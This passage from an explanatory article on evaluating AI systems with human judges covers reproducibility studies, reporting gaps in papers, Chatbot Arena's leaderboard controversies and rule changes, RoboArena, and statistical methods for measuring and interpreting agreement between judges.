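- Experiments in which judges compared outputs averaged 16, against 23 for those in which they rated each output separately.
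- The two worst results, 85 and 150, came from asking judges to count things, such as contradicted facts.

These patterns come from a small collection, not the controlled test that the project had planned. Many of the experiments with large groups of judges also used simple choices, so the effects of group size and simple choices are hard to separate. The counting result is also hard to interpret, because the same groups of judges counted supported facts in the same study with a CV\* of only 12. If contradictions were rare, a small difference between two counts would be a large percentage of the average. Still, the evidence favours BASALT's basic choice of asking people which of two attempts is better.

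When repeat evaluations disagreed with an original, Belz and colleagues asked language models to do the judges' task as a sanity check. On the scientific definitions, the original judges had found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' outputs, while the two new judges found them in 57%, 51% and 54%. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85%, which supports the original ranking. This is reason to suspect that two judges were too few, but language models can share people's errors, so judgments from a third group of people would be stronger evidence.

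### What papers leave out

Newer papers still often omit details of their human evaluations. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts. They looked for 20 details that a reader would need, and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. The median paper reported seven of the 20.

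Most papers stated the number of texts judged (85%) and the number of judges (77%), but only about half described the instructions. Fewer than half (46%) reported agreement between judges, and only 6% described a step for filtering out bad answers. No paper calculated in advance how many judgements it needed. The typical study had three judges, fewer than the seven associated with closer repeat results in ReproHum.

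Mei and colleagues' own figures show how easy it is to make errors. Their method section reports 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The sample paragraph they offer other researchers as a template reports 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same exercise.

Human evaluation is becoming less common in papers on long machine-written text. By one count, 61% of these papers included it in 2023 and 43% in 2025. Among those that still include it, more now use people to check an AI judge, which makes the quality of the human judgments more important.

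For evaluations of agents, William Caban of the software company Red Hat coded 55 papers in *Measurement Without Validity*, with these results:

| Agreement between raters | Papers |
|---|---|
| No measure corrected for chance, or no measure at all | 26 |
| A measure unsuited to the way the ratings were collected | 11 |
| Percentage agreement only | 5 |
| A suitable measure, but no standard for interpreting it | 2 |
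| A suitable measure with a standard and a reason for choosing it | 11 |

Caban coded the papers, and three AI models from NVIDIA, Google and Alibaba then coded them independently. The four agreed well on which measure a paper reported, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. They agreed much less on whether the measure was used properly (0.55), and their estimates of the share of papers with some fault ranged from 61% to 84%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers. No other person coded the papers, so a misunderstanding in the coding instructions could have affected all four.

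The count of 26 is therefore more trustworthy than the headline figure that 80% had some fault. But neither figure estimates the rate in the whole field, because Caban picked papers to illustrate different kinds of failure. Five of the 55 papers contained no ratings to compare. Others scored agents with a program, where the useful check is whether people agree with the program. In one study that Caban cites, a program that searched answers for expected text had a kappa of 0.05 with human raters, whose kappa with each other was 0.84.

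Caban also argues that errors in an evaluation compound. Suppose a language model writes the tasks, another plays the user, and a third judges the result. If each V is a number from 0 to 1 for how valid that stage is, then

V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(judging)

With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, no stage looks terrible, but their product is 0.42. There is evidence of problems at individual stages. On τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, and changing the simulated user moved success rates on the retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points.

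The multiplication has much less support, and Caban presents it as a rule of thumb. The three numbers measure different things: a distance between sets of tasks, a match between simulated and real success rates, and agreement between raters. Errors can also cancel out. If an easy simulated user adds five points to every agent's score and a strict judge subtracts five, the final scores are right. The argument is best taken as a reason to test every stage separately, since a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing is still flawed even when the judges agree perfectly.

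### Ranking by public vote

One of the 26 papers describes Chatbot Arena, a public voting website since renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site first used Elo ratings and later fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. It opened in May 2023 and had collected more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models by the time of an early version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

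The votes are free, and new requests arrive every day, so companies cannot simply memorise a fixed test. However, each visitor judges answers to their own request, and normally nobody else votes on the same two answers. The site can therefore calculate a precise rating even though nobody knows how often two people would agree.

A few votes can decide which of two closely ranked models comes first. For a model that wins half of its 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a two-point lead on the site's scale, which matches Elo's, corresponds to about nine extra wins. Deleting 17 of the model's wins, or 0.6% of its votes, would erase that lead. The 95% margin of error from 3,000 votes is about 12 points either way, so the order of two models that close was already uncertain.

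In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena using records of about two million votes on 243 models. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Their main complaint was that some companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, look at the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

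Each score depends partly on chance, so the best of several scores is too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

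The identical copies' scores have margins of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high on average. A larger gain would require versions that really differ, in which case choosing the one people like best is partly a legitimate improvement. It is still unfair to competitors with one entry, who do not get the same choice.

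Access to data was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. They found that training a model on more of the site's data raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the site had stopped showing 205 models but listed only 47 as retired. If two groups of models are rarely compared, the formula has little data for ranking one group against the other.

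LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that LMArena's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that the experiment did not measure a gain on the site itself because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests scored by an AI judge. The objection about ArenaHard is sound, because the close correlation between its rankings and the site's need not hold for a model trained on the site's data. But publishing the policy does not remove the bias from choosing the best of many scores.

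Like private testing, submitting a customised model can produce an unrepresentative score. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please voters. The site promised new rules and released more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection.

### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets every company test several versions of a model privately if the site has room. Arena treats a score from votes cast before a model's release as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. This is a good way to correct for luck, because the luck that put a version first should not carry over to new votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

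The policy does not adopt Singh and colleagues' proposals to publish every private score and set a fixed limit on the number of versions tested, such as three at a time. Companies still receive conversations from their private tests, so those that test more versions can learn more about what voters like.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a further change in May 2026. The site had been turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and it began to count these votes. Visitors favoured the model on the left, and also models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added both effects to the formula, which in simplified form becomes

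P(left model wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill difference + a + b × c)))

Here a is the advantage of being on the left, and b is the advantage of coming from the same company. c is 1 if only the left model comes from the same company, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. If a were 0.1, the left model would win 52.5% of the time against an equally good one. The fit estimates a and b from the votes so that they no longer inflate either model's estimated skill, but this works only for biases that someone has thought of.

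In June 2026, Arena added a leaderboard for agents that relies on user behaviour, such as downloading a file or asking for another try, instead of votes alone. One of its scores originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after a user's correction. This gave a careless model more chances to earn credit than one that was right the first time, so in September Arena began to assess every turn. Behaviour is no easier to interpret than votes, but because Arena announced the change, readers could distinguish score changes caused by the new formula from those caused by improvements in a model.

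### Comparing robots in different places

Comparisons on physical robots take more work because someone has to set up the objects and run the machine. Laboratories usually standardise the tasks or bring all the robots to one site. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at different sites instead choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two control programs on the same task without knowing which is which, and say which did better. The organisers combine these preferences into one ranking.

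Pairing helps because a dim room or a slippery table affects both programs. A strict evaluator also skews the results less than if she scored each program separately, because she applies the same standard to both.

*RoboArena* compared seven programs more than 600 times, or about 29 times for each of the 21 possible pairs. The result for a single close pair would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, although fitting all the results together narrows it. The paper reports a more accurate ranking than conventional testing at one site, but this claim depends on the fuller ranking used as the truth. If that ranking also comes from varied tasks at many sites, it will tend to favour a method that samples the same variety. Such a ranking is probably the right standard for a general-purpose robot, but it may not be for a robot that will work in a single warehouse.

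### Carelessness and taste

Judges in both ReproHum's experiments and Arena may disagree because someone was careless or because they have different preferences. Mei and colleagues add a third cause, unclear instructions, and warn that agreement scores don't distinguish these causes. If half the judges of a Minecraft house love towers and the other half hate them, kappa can be close to zero, as it would be if everyone clicked at random.

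Showing judges some of the same pairs twice can separate these cases. Suppose judges repeat their own verdict 85% of the time but agree with one another only 65% of the time. If each judge has a settled preference on every pair and independently slips with probability e, then

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.85

so e is about 8%. Two judges with the same preferences would therefore also agree 85% of the time, and two with opposite preferences 15%. If q is the share of pairs on which their preferences match, then

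0.85 × q + 0.15 × (1 − q) = 0.65

which gives q = 0.71. These judges want different things on 29% of pairs, and their slips account for the rest of the disagreement. The repeats should come late enough that judges have forgotten their first answers, or they will look more consistent than they are.

If an evaluator misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time, this calculation would not distinguish the misunderstanding from taste. Researchers can test for this by clarifying the instructions and repeating the evaluation, or by including pairs with a definite answer, such as a house with a roof and an empty field.

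More judges will average out slips, and a filter can remove people who fail cases with a definite answer, but neither remedy is right for differences in taste. Dropping everyone who disagrees with the majority would raise the agreement figure by excluding the people who hate towers. It is better to report how the ranking changes between groups of judges, or to state in the task whose preferences count.

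### Practices with evidence behind them

The flaws that ReproHum uncovered are the best reason to fix the protocol in advance, including the rule for excluding answers, and to test it on a few judges first. The written protocol should include the outputs and screens that judges see, since these were the hardest things to recover later. It need not control every detail. ReproHum's organisers gave up trying to copy the original evaluations exactly because they thought a sound result should survive small differences.

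At least two judges need to rate some of the same pairs, because otherwise agreement can't be measured. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, agreement was calculated on a median of 190 items. If judges agree on 70% of 190 items, the 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 77%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. Papers should report the raw percentage of agreement, a measure corrected for chance and how often judges chose each answer.

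None of these studies ran the same evaluation with and without hiding the systems' names, so the case for blinding is mainly that it takes little effort and removes an obvious source of bias. Graders may still recognise a model's style, as they often could in GDPval. The bias towards the left-hand answer on Arena is direct evidence for randomising sides as well.

Ranks also need margins of error. To calculate them, researchers can resample the verdicts with replacement, refit the ratings, and repeat this a thousand times. If an agent ranks between second and sixth in 95% of the fits, the leaderboard should report that range. When many verdicts concern the same few attempts, as in BASALT, researchers should resample whole seeds, keeping each seed's verdicts together, or the margins will be too narrow.

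Releasing every individual verdict helps other people repeat and audit an evaluation. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, failed to reproduce a study of how fluent machine-written text was. Their judges leaned more towards one of the systems, but the researchers could do little to find out why without the original judges' individual answers. Singh and colleagues could audit Chatbot Arena largely because it had published many of its votes.

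Agreement within one group of judges does not show that another group would reach the same result, so an important ranking also needs a repeat with new judges. Two repeats are better than one because repeats can disagree. When two ReproHum laboratories compared the same pair of summarising systems, one confirmed the original winner and the other reversed the result. At the $4.87 BASALT paid per comparison, 500 new comparisons would cost about $2,400, a sixth of what its organisers spent on judging in 2022.
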